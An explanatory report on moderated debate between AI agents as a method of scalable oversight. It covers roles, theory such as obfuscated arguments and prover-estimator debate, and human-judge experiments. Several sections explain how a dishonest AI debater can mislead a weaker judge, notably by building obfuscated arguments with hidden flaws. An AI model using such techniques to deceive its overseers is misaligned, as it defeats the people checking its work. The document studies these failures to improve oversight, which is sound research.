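# Moderated debate between AI agents: does it lead to more reliable conclusions?

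## What is a moderated debate between AI agents, and what is a reflex thread?

In a moderated debate between AI agents, two or more AI programs argue over a question, another agent or program runs the exchange, and a judge or a vote settles the answer. The programs are nearly always language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write arguments and criticise other arguments. A language model becomes an *agent* when the software around it gives it a goal, a memory of what has happened so far and often tools, such as a search engine, and lets it act over several steps.

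Researchers build such debates to get more correct answers from existing models, and to help a person or a weaker model supervise an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. The problem of supervising such a system is called *scalable oversight*.

Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found no widely accepted definition of debate among agents, so this report defines four terms. A *debater* is an agent that argues for an answer or criticises another agent's answer. The *judge* is the person or AI model that reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. The *moderator* is the agent or program that runs the exchange. It assigns turns, enforces the rules, decides what evidence is admissible, sometimes writes summaries and sometimes ends the debate. A *reflex thread* is a fast automatic check that runs alongside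 the debate and acts on a fixed trigger without deliberating, for instance by blocking a statement or halting a round. Nobody seems to have tested all of these parts together, so the evidence covers them separately.

### An invented debate

Suppose someone asks in which year Sweden began to drive on the right, and the candidate answers are 1963 and 1967. The correct answer is 1967; 1963 is the year parliament voted for the change. Two debaters can read an encyclopedia article on the subject. The judge, a smaller model, sees only the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters show it.

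The moderator opens by assigning 1967 to debater A and 1963 to debater B. It allows two rounds of 100 words each and requires every quotation to match the article word for word. Both debaters write their opening statements at the same time, so neither can reply to the other yet. A quotes a line about the September morning in 1967 when cars across the country changed sides. B quotes a line saying that parliament approved right-hand traffic in 1963. Before the statements reach the judge, the reflex thread compares each quotation with the article. Both match, so it does nothing, and the judge receives two real quotations with no good way to choose between them.

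In the second round, A points out that B's line is about a vote in parliament, not about the roads. B has nothing left to quote, and writes in quotation marks that drivers kept to the right from the autumn of 1963. The reflex thread finds no such sentence in the article, so it blocks the statement and notifies the moderator. It checks only whether the quoted words appear in the article, not whether the claim is plausible. The moderator makes the slower decision of whether to cancel B's turn or let B try again. It allows one retry, and B repeats the claim without quotation marks. The two rounds are then over, so the moderator closes the debate and passes the transcript to the judge with a note that one quotation failed the check. The judge reasons that a country can vote for a change years before making it, and picks 1967.

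The reflex thread caught the fabricated quotation, but it could not have caught B's opening statement, which was misleading though true. Only A's reply exposed that problem. If A had missed it, the debate might have settled on 1963 even though it was well run.

Most of these rules have counterparts in real experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words. Both debaters wrote at the same time, because earlier work had suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second, and every debate was produced in both orders. The hidden article comes from experiments such as *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), in which the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not. *On scalable oversight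 with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) supplied a tool that checks whether a quoted passage appears in the source.

### Two traditions that share a word

The Swedish example is a *judge-mediated debate*, in which agents try to convince a judge who takes no side. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this form in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight. In their proposal, two equally capable AI systems argue before a less capable human. They hoped the argument would expose enough flaws in each side's case for the human to choose correctly. The human's verdicts can then be used to train the systems by rewarding the winner.

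In judge-mediated debates, the experimenters often assign the sides, as the moderator did above, so one debater must defend a falsehood. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the agents hold their own opinions instead. A proposer produces a solution and argues for it, and a critic then agrees or disagrees. The judge rules on whether the solution is correct, and the agents can both win or both lose.

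*Group debate* works differently. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, ran several copies of one model on the same question. Each copy answers alone, then reads the others' answers and reasoning and may revise its own, and after a few rounds the group usually converges. On the Swedish question, three agents might start with 1967, 1963 and 1967. The second agent reads the other two, notices that it has confused the vote with the switch, and changes its answer. A final vote gives 1967 by three to nil. (It could also go the other way, if the agent with the wrong date wrote the most confident paragraph.)

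Group debate and oversight research differ more in what they assume about the agents than in whether they use a judge. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, contrasts the convergent design of Du and colleagues with one by Liang and colleagues, who told two debaters to disagree and had a judge pick the winner or call another round. Liang and colleagues still aimed for better answers rather than supervision. In group debate the agents cooperate and are typically equals: in 81.5% of the designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued, some version of the debate ran on a single underlying model. Oversight research assumes that the judge is weaker than the debaters and that the debaters may have reason to mislead. A result from one setting is therefore only weak evidence about the other.

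### Moderator and judge

In the invented debate, the moderator controlled when agents spoke, and a separate judge decided which year was right. Real systems often blur this distinction. Motger and colleagues found a judge in 38.4% of designs and a coordinating "leader" or moderator in 17.2%, and noted that a single agent may hold several of these roles. An agent's name may not show its role either, since the one that issues the final answer may be called a "judge", "moderator" or "captain". *Multi-Agent Debate*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AgentScope, gives its "moderator" the judge's task of deciding after each round whether the debate has produced the correct answer.

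*Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately merges the roles by training one model to handle monitoring (whether the debate is still making progress), control (whether it should continue) and adjudication (what the answer is). After each round, the model reads the debaters' latest responses and outputs an instruction either to continue or to stop, along with a final answer if it stops.

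At the other extreme, a moderator can be a few lines of code. Carro and colleagues used a fixed number of turns and a word limit, and no agent could change how the exchange ran.

There are at least two reasons to distinguish these roles when reading the evidence. If one agent both ends the debate and answers the question, we cannot tell from the overall score whether a rise in accuracy came from better timing or a better judge. Combining the roles also gives that agent more influence, because it could end the debate as soon as it hears the answer it already favoured. An agent that writes summaries can have similar influence. In some of the designs that Motger and colleagues describe, the judge reads only another agent's summary, so whatever the summary omits cannot affect the verdict.

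### What "reflex" means

"Reflex thread" is not an established term. Motger and colleagues list debaters, judges, summarisers, leaders, verifiers and editors, but no reflex role. The closest role is the verifier, which checks whether statements are correct and appears in only 6% of designs. Many verifiers are language models that reason about what they check, which a reflex thread does not do.

Both words in "reflex thread" come from other fields. In computing, a thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program. "Reflex" is used mostly in the design of robots and other agents that must react faster than a language model can respond, where it has two uses that are easy to confuse.

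In one use, a reflex interrupts slower thinking. *TypeGo* (Chen, Schott and Zhong, 2026) describes a control system for a four-legged robot in which language models plan while a separate layer checks simple rules at high frequency, such as "step back half a metre when anything comes within 0.2 metres of the front". A language model translates each rule into ordinary program code in advance, so no model needs to run at the moment of danger. When a rule fires, it takes control of whatever parts of the body it needs, and the interrupted task resumes afterwards. Chen and colleagues compare this to an interrupt handler, the part of an operating system that makes a processor pause its current work to deal with something urgent.

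In the other use, a reflex is a fast path for actions that an earlier debate has already approved. *Effector*, a software library by the developer ronviers for coordinating groups of agents, uses the word this way. Once the agents have agreed on an action, the system issues a token that authorises it. The next matching request goes through without a debate, as long as the token is still valid and the situation looks similar enough. This does not improve the debate itself, but it saves time, since a full three-round debate takes 30 to 120 seconds by the developer's figures and the reflex check takes under two milliseconds.

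A reflex thread in a moderated debate is a reflex that interrupts the debate. Effector has a similar mechanism called "gates", which use numerical thresholds. With the default settings, one gate cancels a hypothesis once the weight of objections reaches half the weight of support. Another reacts when a round has barely moved the balance, and a stronger model can then arbitrate. The triggers are fixed arithmetic, but a language model supplies the numbers, so the quality of the check depends on that model's scoring.

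Two other designs resemble a reflex thread but differ from it. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) perhaps comes closest in wording, with a "reactive thread" that runs beside a "planning thread". But the reactive thread is a language model that chooses the agent's next move under a tight time limit, using whatever the planning thread has worked out so far. It still does some brief reasoning, which a reflex thread would not do. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025), a fixed rule picks each action immediately, and a slower process corrects the plan later if the surroundings have changed. The slow process therefore checks the fast one, whereas a reflex thread is a fast process that monitors a slower debate.

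### More reliable than what?

One arrangement is more reliable than another if it reaches the correct answer more often. Researchers measure this on questions whose answers they already know and report accuracy, the share answered correctly. These questions stand in for the cases people care about most, where no answer key exists. Accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is. If nine in ten proposed solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything scores 90%, so Elasky and colleagues use a measure that weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally.

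A score for debate means little without a baseline. The simplest is a *lone judge*, who sees the question and the candidate answers but no arguments. If debate does not beat the lone judge, the arguments have added nothing. But the lone judge is easy to beat when the debaters have a text that the judge lacks, because any honest quotation gives the judge new information. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested a judge who could read the text. Debate beat the judge without the text but not the judge with it. On tasks with no hidden text, debate's advantage over the lone judge was small or absent.

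Oversight researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI adviser argues for one answer, nobody argues back, and the judge may be able to ask questions. Experimenters normally make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that debate's lead over consultancy in the main experiments holds under this condition. The condition matters a great deal. If a coin flip decides which side the adviser defends, a judge who believes every adviser is right 50% of the time. If the adviser instead chooses its own answer, a version called *open consultancy*, and chooses correctly nine times in ten, the same judge is right 90% of the time. A debate that brings the judge to 75% would therefore beat consultancy with assigned answers by 25 points but lose to open consultancy by 15.

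Researchers disagree about which version of consultancy is a fair baseline. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy because forcing an adviser to defend answers it would not endorse makes the baseline artificially weak, and Kenton and colleagues concede that ordinary consultancy is probably a weak baseline. But assigning the answer by coin flip shows whether the judge can tell a good case from a bad one. Kenton and colleagues found that in open consultancy their judges were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. A high score in open consultancy therefore mostly reflects a well-informed and honest adviser, while oversight is meant for advisers that are neither. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes another variant, double consultancy, which the researchers who introduced it found to be the strongest of their baselines. The judge reads a separate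 case for each side but no rebuttals, so any advantage debate has over double consultancy must come from the exchange between the debaters.

Group debate should be compared with a vote that uses the same amount of computing. Three agents that debate for three rounds produce nine answers. The same amount of computing could instead produce nine independent answers from the same model, followed by a majority vote, a method known as self-consistency. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran both across 23 fairly small models. On a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, a single agent averaged 69.9%, debate 76.5% and the nine-answer vote 76.8%, so debate beat the single agent but not the vote. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports a similar pattern when the single agent gets room to reason at length. One small model scored 81.5% on school mathematics problems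 when working alone and 91.4% in a debating group, but a vote among independent answers produced the same gain without any messages between agents.

A vote is a less useful baseline for oversight. If the overseer suspects that a model is misleading, nine copies of it may well mislead in the same way, so counting their answers does not help.

Whether two methods use equal resources depends on what one counts. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, debate and the vote that matched it generated about the same amount of text. But debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) once reading was included, because the agents reread one another's answers in every round. It also took 1.6 times as long.

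## Why should an argument between two AIs lead a weaker judge to the truth?

In the Swedish example, the judge knew less than either debater but chose correctly because one debater had a reason to point out the flaws in the other's case. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases its proposal for judged debate on that incentive. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then decides which agent said the most useful true things. The game is *zero-sum*: one agent's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's mistakes pass.

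The case for debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a lying agent should expect to lose, and two agents that practise against each other for long enough should both end up telling the truth as persuasively as they can. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others. Once training has taught the agents to answer honestly, a user could take their answer without running the debate.

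A debate between two AIs can be short because it follows a single line of argument. "AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two players, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither lists the beaches or average temperatures, because each player gives only the most damaging reply, and whoever runs out of replies loses. The full reason for the answer is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments that no judge could read. But if both players are strong, the one branch they choose is evidence about the rest, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game and counting the score.

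### How far a weak judge can reach

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they need, to study how much debate can help a weaker judge. They replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Polynomial time is the usual standard for a manageable computation.

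Working alone, H can answer the problems in the class P. If an agent may hand H a proposed solution, H can also deal with the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find (a completed sudoku, for instance). An opponent extends the range further. Alice offers x in support of the answer "yes" to question q, Bob sees x and offers an objection y, and H rules. The right answer is "yes" if

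there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets H settle a harder kind of problem. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for every problem in the class PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under whom optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE contains all the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include playing perfectly in a game of Go with a limited number of turns and counting the prime numbers below some enormous number.

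The result assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy rather than a forecast. It does show that a weak judge can, in principle, use a debate to decide questions that the judge could not have answered or checked alone.

### Ten halvings

A small example, adapted from the way Irving and colleagues count primes, shows the mechanism. A ledger has 1,024 entries that add up to 500,000, but Alice claims the total is 500,007. The judge can add two numbers and look up one entry, but doesn't have time to add up the ledger. Bob has added it up and knows that Alice is wrong.

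Alice must first state the sum of each half. The true sums are 248,300 and 251,700, but her figures must add up to 500,007 or the judge would notice. At least one of them must therefore be false. Say she gives 248,300 and 251,707. Bob names the second half. Alice must now divide 251,707 between entries 513–768 and entries 769–1,024, so at least one of these sums must also be false. Bob names a quarter with a false sum, which narrows the dispute to 256 entries. They continue in the same way, and after ten halvings only one entry is left. Alice says that entry 871 is 519. The judge looks it up, finds 512, and Bob wins.

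The judge has done ten additions and one look-up instead of 1,023 additions and 1,024 look-ups. With ten more halvings, the judge could check a ledger of more than a million entries. Alice gains nothing by spreading the error over both halves, because Bob can then dispute either. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have ended at an entry that matched her claim, whichever halves he disputed.

The example takes a good deal for granted:

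- The question splits into parts, and the judge can check how the parts combine. Addition is about as easy as this gets.
- The ledger doesn't change, and neither debater can fake the judge's look-up. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.
- Nothing in the ledger depends on chance. If each step of a calculation involved a random draw, a liar could choose draws that look plausible one at a time and together are wildly improbable.
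- Both debaters want to win, and they can't do better by colluding.
- Bob can tell which half is wrong at every turn, which means that he can do roughly as much arithmetic as Alice.
- Alice has to give both figures when asked and can't revise them later.
- The judge makes no slips and accepts that one bad entry sinks the total, however well Alice has argued about the rest.

Human judges could easily fail the last of these. Irving and colleagues worried that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that some arguments depend on concepts the judge has never learned.

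### The first experiment

The 2018 proposal included one small test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that never saw a whole image. It recognised the digit 59.4% of the time from six bright pixels chosen at random, and 48.2% of the time from four. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge then decided which of the two claimed digits better fitted the revealed pixels.

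The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though Irving and colleagues counted an image as a win only if the honest debater beat all nine possible lies. These results depended heavily on the liar committing to a lie in advance. When the liar named no digit and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

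This is weak evidence for debate between language models. The lone judge saw random pixels, whereas in the debate an informed and honest player chose half of them, so part of the gain might well have appeared without an opponent. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations per move against the judge, and neither could misreport a pixel. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected the cause was a rule that allowed only bright pixels as evidence, which prevented an honest player from revealing the dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

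### Obfuscated arguments

Bob won the ledger dispute because he could always tell which half contained the error. Suppose instead that he knows the total is wrong, perhaps because a checksum fails, but can't add up 512 numbers. Then he has to guess which half to dispute each time. If there is one bad entry, his chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, which is no better than checking a single entry at random.

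In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran between people, many on physics problems. They fixed a series of weaknesses in the rules but found no fix for the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a few fatal errors that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

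Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Standard tests show quickly that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of those statements is false, and an honest debater who could always say which would be able to factor the number. (Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular trick would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain why testing for primality is easier than factoring. The physics arguments had no such telltale feature.)

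A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, asserts it, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected a set of false premises from which almost anything follows.

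The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are often just as long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of one honest argument and already had around 30 steps. The judge would often have needed at least 99% confidence at the final steps to side with the honest debater. A dishonest critic can also claim that a sound argument must contain an error somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge then sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it, another who doesn't, and a sampled step that looks fine.

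This undermines the hope raised by the PSPACE result. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could have verified themselves. In complexity theory terms, debate can then settle only claims in a class called MA, rather than all of PSPACE. MA roughly covers claims with a proof short enough to write out in full and give to a checker that may use random numbers.

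### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accepted that limit and asked what debate can do within it. Their debates are "doubly efficient" because both the judge and the honest debater need only a realistic amount of computing, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

The task consists of explicit instructions that take T steps to carry out, and some steps call for a human judgement. Alice writes out every step. Bob has followed the same instructions and points to one step that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads that step and whatever it depends on, then decides whether the step is correct. For any task that takes polynomial time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side always wins, that it does little more work than is needed to carry out the task once, and that the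 number of human judgements stays the same however large T is.

Human judgements are rarely so clear-cut, so a second protocol allows for disagreement between raters. In one example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and is told to leave out any with a clear methodological flaw. She leaves one out and estimates a three in four chance that a human would see such a flaw in it. Bob can accept her estimate or stop the debate there. If he stops it, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

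Small errors in thousands of such estimates could add up, so this protocol also requires that if the probabilities of the human judgements all shift by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. The honest side then wins with a probability of at least 3/5, which repetition can raise, and the number of human judgements depends on K² instead of T. That number can still be large. With K equal to 1, the judge has to measure a disputed probability to within about 1 part in 600, and the constants in the published protocol imply roughly 20 million ratings of the same item. Far fewer would presumably be enough, but the theorem is meant to show how the number of judgements grows, not to estimate how many are needed in practice.

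The more serious restriction is that the transcript must contain the complete argument. Obfuscation fails here because Alice has to write out her check that a number has no factors in some range, not just assert the result, and Bob can redo the check line by line. But this limits the method to conclusions whose complete justification a debater can write down and a very patient human could verify. It doesn't help an expert who is right because of long experience but couldn't spell out the reasons step by step.

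### Making the prover find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims into parts but gives the second debater an easier job. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to give each subclaim a probability of being true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. She earns points when Bob's new estimates differ from his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and Bob loses what she gains. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

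Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, one of them false, and nobody knows which. Bob says each is 90% likely to be true. Alice now has to show that one of his figures is wrong, but she can't find the false subclaim either. She will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points, and if she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore loses under these rules when neither side can find the flaw, whereas Bob lost under the 2018 rules.

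Bob could try to abuse this by casting a little doubt on every part of an honest argument. The protocol therefore protects only *stable* arguments, those whose conclusions change only to a limited extent when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly. The number ρ (rho) measures stability, and a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose Alice says that most studies support a drug, and two thirds do. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies, and ρ is 4. If an argument has q steps and all of them must be true, ρ is q.

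The main theorem has two halves:

- An honest Alice who has a stable way of splitting the claim, and who knows the answer to every subclaim, can expect a score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ over d rounds, whatever Bob does.
- Against any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob, with computing needs not too far above hers, who holds her average score to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error.

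So Alice does best by answering correctly. If she has to commit to a strategy first and Bob adapts to it, she will be right on all but a small fraction of questions. The second half of the theorem holds even when her argument is unstable, so the protocol errs towards rejecting sound but unstable arguments. These may well include mathematical proofs, where one wrong step invalidates the whole argument.

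The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong. The bound on Bob's computing grows with 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, a factor of more than a billion for the ten in the example, so each claim can be split into only a few subclaims at a time. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but not that ordinary training would find him. The procedure that constructs him needs the true answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say nobody could run it.

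### Sampling in place of finding

The first version of the prover-estimator theorem contained an error in its definition of stability, which three of the theorem's later co-authors found and repaired. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by the same three and Brown-Cohen, presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in those answers. If that sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob draws a subclaim at random, with more weight on the ones that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues there. After d rounds, a human checks the remaining subclaim.

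Suppose that 99 published papers bear on a question and Alice says that two thirds of them support her. If the majority is really against her, about a quarter or more of the papers she cites must be wrong or misdescribed, so checking one at random exposes her about one time in four. If she claims only 50 of the 99, the protocol rejects her argument, because a single bad paper could overturn the result and Bob would have to check all 50.

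Li and colleagues proved that if Alice gives a false answer, she loses any single run with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. When ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 290 runs would give a 99% chance of catching her. Checking the same tree completely, with 99 subclaims at each split, would cover nearly a million items. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. This is a considerable improvement on prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

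They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better under the same assumptions. As long as human judgement is a black box that can be consulted but not inspected, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ consultations to find a flaw reliably. The protocol is *instance-optimal* because this holds for each problem, not just the hardest ones.

In the ledger example, Alice's total stands only if both halves are right, so ρ is 2 at each level and ρᵈ is 1,024 over ten levels. The new protocol would therefore catch a single bad entry no faster than random look-ups would. The original 2018 debate needed only one pass because Bob could see which half was wrong. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob never uses that ability, and they leave open whether some protocol could use it without bringing obfuscation back.

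If Bob only samples, the judge may not need him. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any correct answer in PSPACE. But the proof fails when the computation consults a black box such as human judgement, which is why oversight researchers turned to two debaters. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that real debaters will be equally able and properly motivated, with one of them truthful. They recover a single-prover method for cases where the result survives errors in a small fraction ε of the human answers. In one version the judge needs roughly 1/ε spot checks. Their method requires someone to fix the whole computation in advance, whereas a debate can split a claim as it proceeds, so neither approach covers everything the other does. Still, for conclusions that rest on plenty of redundant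 evidence, the theory gives no clear reason to prefer two debaters to one prover and some well-chosen spot checks.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to debaters with unlimited computing power. It measures the judge's work by *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to decide correctly.

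Any fixed yes-or-no computation can be laid out as a circuit of simple logical operations, called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. Naming one gate out of s takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the problems a judge can settle with a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the input length are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed hint of polynomial length for each input length.

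They give a figure of about 20 queries for an input of a million bits, but that is the minimum for a question whose answer depends on every bit. Their upper bound for a circuit with a trillion gates is 43 queries, which is still very few.

Only the judge saves work. Alice's transcript can be enormous, and Bob has to find the bad gate in it, a requirement that obfuscated arguments exploit. A query here means reading one bit, while a human judge may need an hour to decide whether a study is flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and tests with actual language models as open problems.

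### Someone has to enforce the rules

All of these proofs assume that the rules hold every time. The ledger debate works only if Alice gives both sums and doesn't change them later. The protocol for disputed human judgements relies on copies of the debaters that can't communicate with each other, and prover-estimator debate needs random draws that neither side can influence. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice must lose at once if her answers don't add up to her claim. In the query-counting model, the debaters may write anything they like, and only the judge enforces the structure.

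This works in theory, where the judge is a program that never gets tired, but a person who reads a few dozen bits of a vast transcript can't also make sure that the debaters have stayed on the subject. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem with human debaters. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, or made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. They could also make the debate return to the same question indefinitely. To counter these tactics, Barnes and Christiano added rules that required debaters to state explicit claims and pursue one objection at a time. An opponent could question a saved copy of a debater, taken at the moment it made a statement. Debaters lost a small part of their score for choosing where the debate went next.

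The theoretical case for a moderator is that the guarantees hold only if the protocol is followed, and a breach that nobody catches can void them. A simple program can do much of the checking, such as whether two sums add up or whether a debater has altered an earlier figure. It is harder to tell whether a set of subclaims would settle the main claim if they were all true, and Li and colleagues assume that people can easily judge this. None of the theorems covers a moderator who summarises the arguments or decides when the judge has heard enough. Such a moderator could change the outcome, so the proofs would need a further assumption about the moderator's honesty and competence.

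## Do human judges reach the truth more often after hearing a debate?

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate, they left the question of whether people can recognise the truthful side to future experiments. Researchers have been testing this since 2022, with mixed results. People who judged a debate about a text they had not read did far better than people who had to guess, and usually better than people who heard a single adviser. When judges could look at the text themselves, hearing the arguments did not help. In an October 2026 experiment with detective stories, judges did about as well as chance.

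### Two early failures

The debaters in the first experiments were human. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for one of two answers to a question about each story. Each argument could include up to 500 characters of text and three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

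The judges were 194 people recruited online, who had 90 seconds with the story before choosing an answer. They saw only the story on some questions, the story with the excerpts marked on others, and the marked story plus the arguments on the rest. Marking the excerpts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. About half the questions had a wrong answer that looked plausible to both hurried and careful readers. On those questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

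This was barely a debate, since neither writer could answer the other. The same group therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They kept the best 16 of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and excerpts, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% when they read the rebuttals as well. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, and rewarding judges for abstaining when unsure did not make the arguments more useful.

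One question suggests why the rebuttals had so little effect. It asked what an alien ship's main concern was, and the wrong answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending this answer quoted the ship's worry that its masters would be displeased by damaged passengers, and called that typical of bounty hunters. In the rebuttal, the opposing writer correctly pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. That ought to settle the matter, but it is hard to confirm in five minutes that something is missing from a story. The first writer had meanwhile called the honest argument deceptive, so the judge was left with two competing accusations.

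### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used similar stories and questions but let only the debaters read the story. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and six belonged to the research team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of highlighted quotations, which the judge knew were exact. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and lost a few points for each extra round. In consultancy, the adviser had twice the space, so the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

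Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. In 91% of debates, they initially gave the correct answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so they had almost no basis for choosing beforehand. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

The ten-point lead is fairly weak evidence by itself. If debate and consultancy were equally good, a gap that large would turn up about 4% of the time. The study ran from February to August with a changing group of participants, and Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy only in June, so some of the gap could come from differences in who took part at different times.

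When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer did better than consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. One reason was that GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 60% of the time when a human adviser was dishonest and 87% of the time when GPT-4 was. They were right less often (74%) when GPT-4 argued for the correct answer. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much of the story as the human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted was repetition.

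In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues used stronger AI debaters on the same kind of question. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model acting as judge picked the most convincing one. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, selected for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another. Each received 47 questions.

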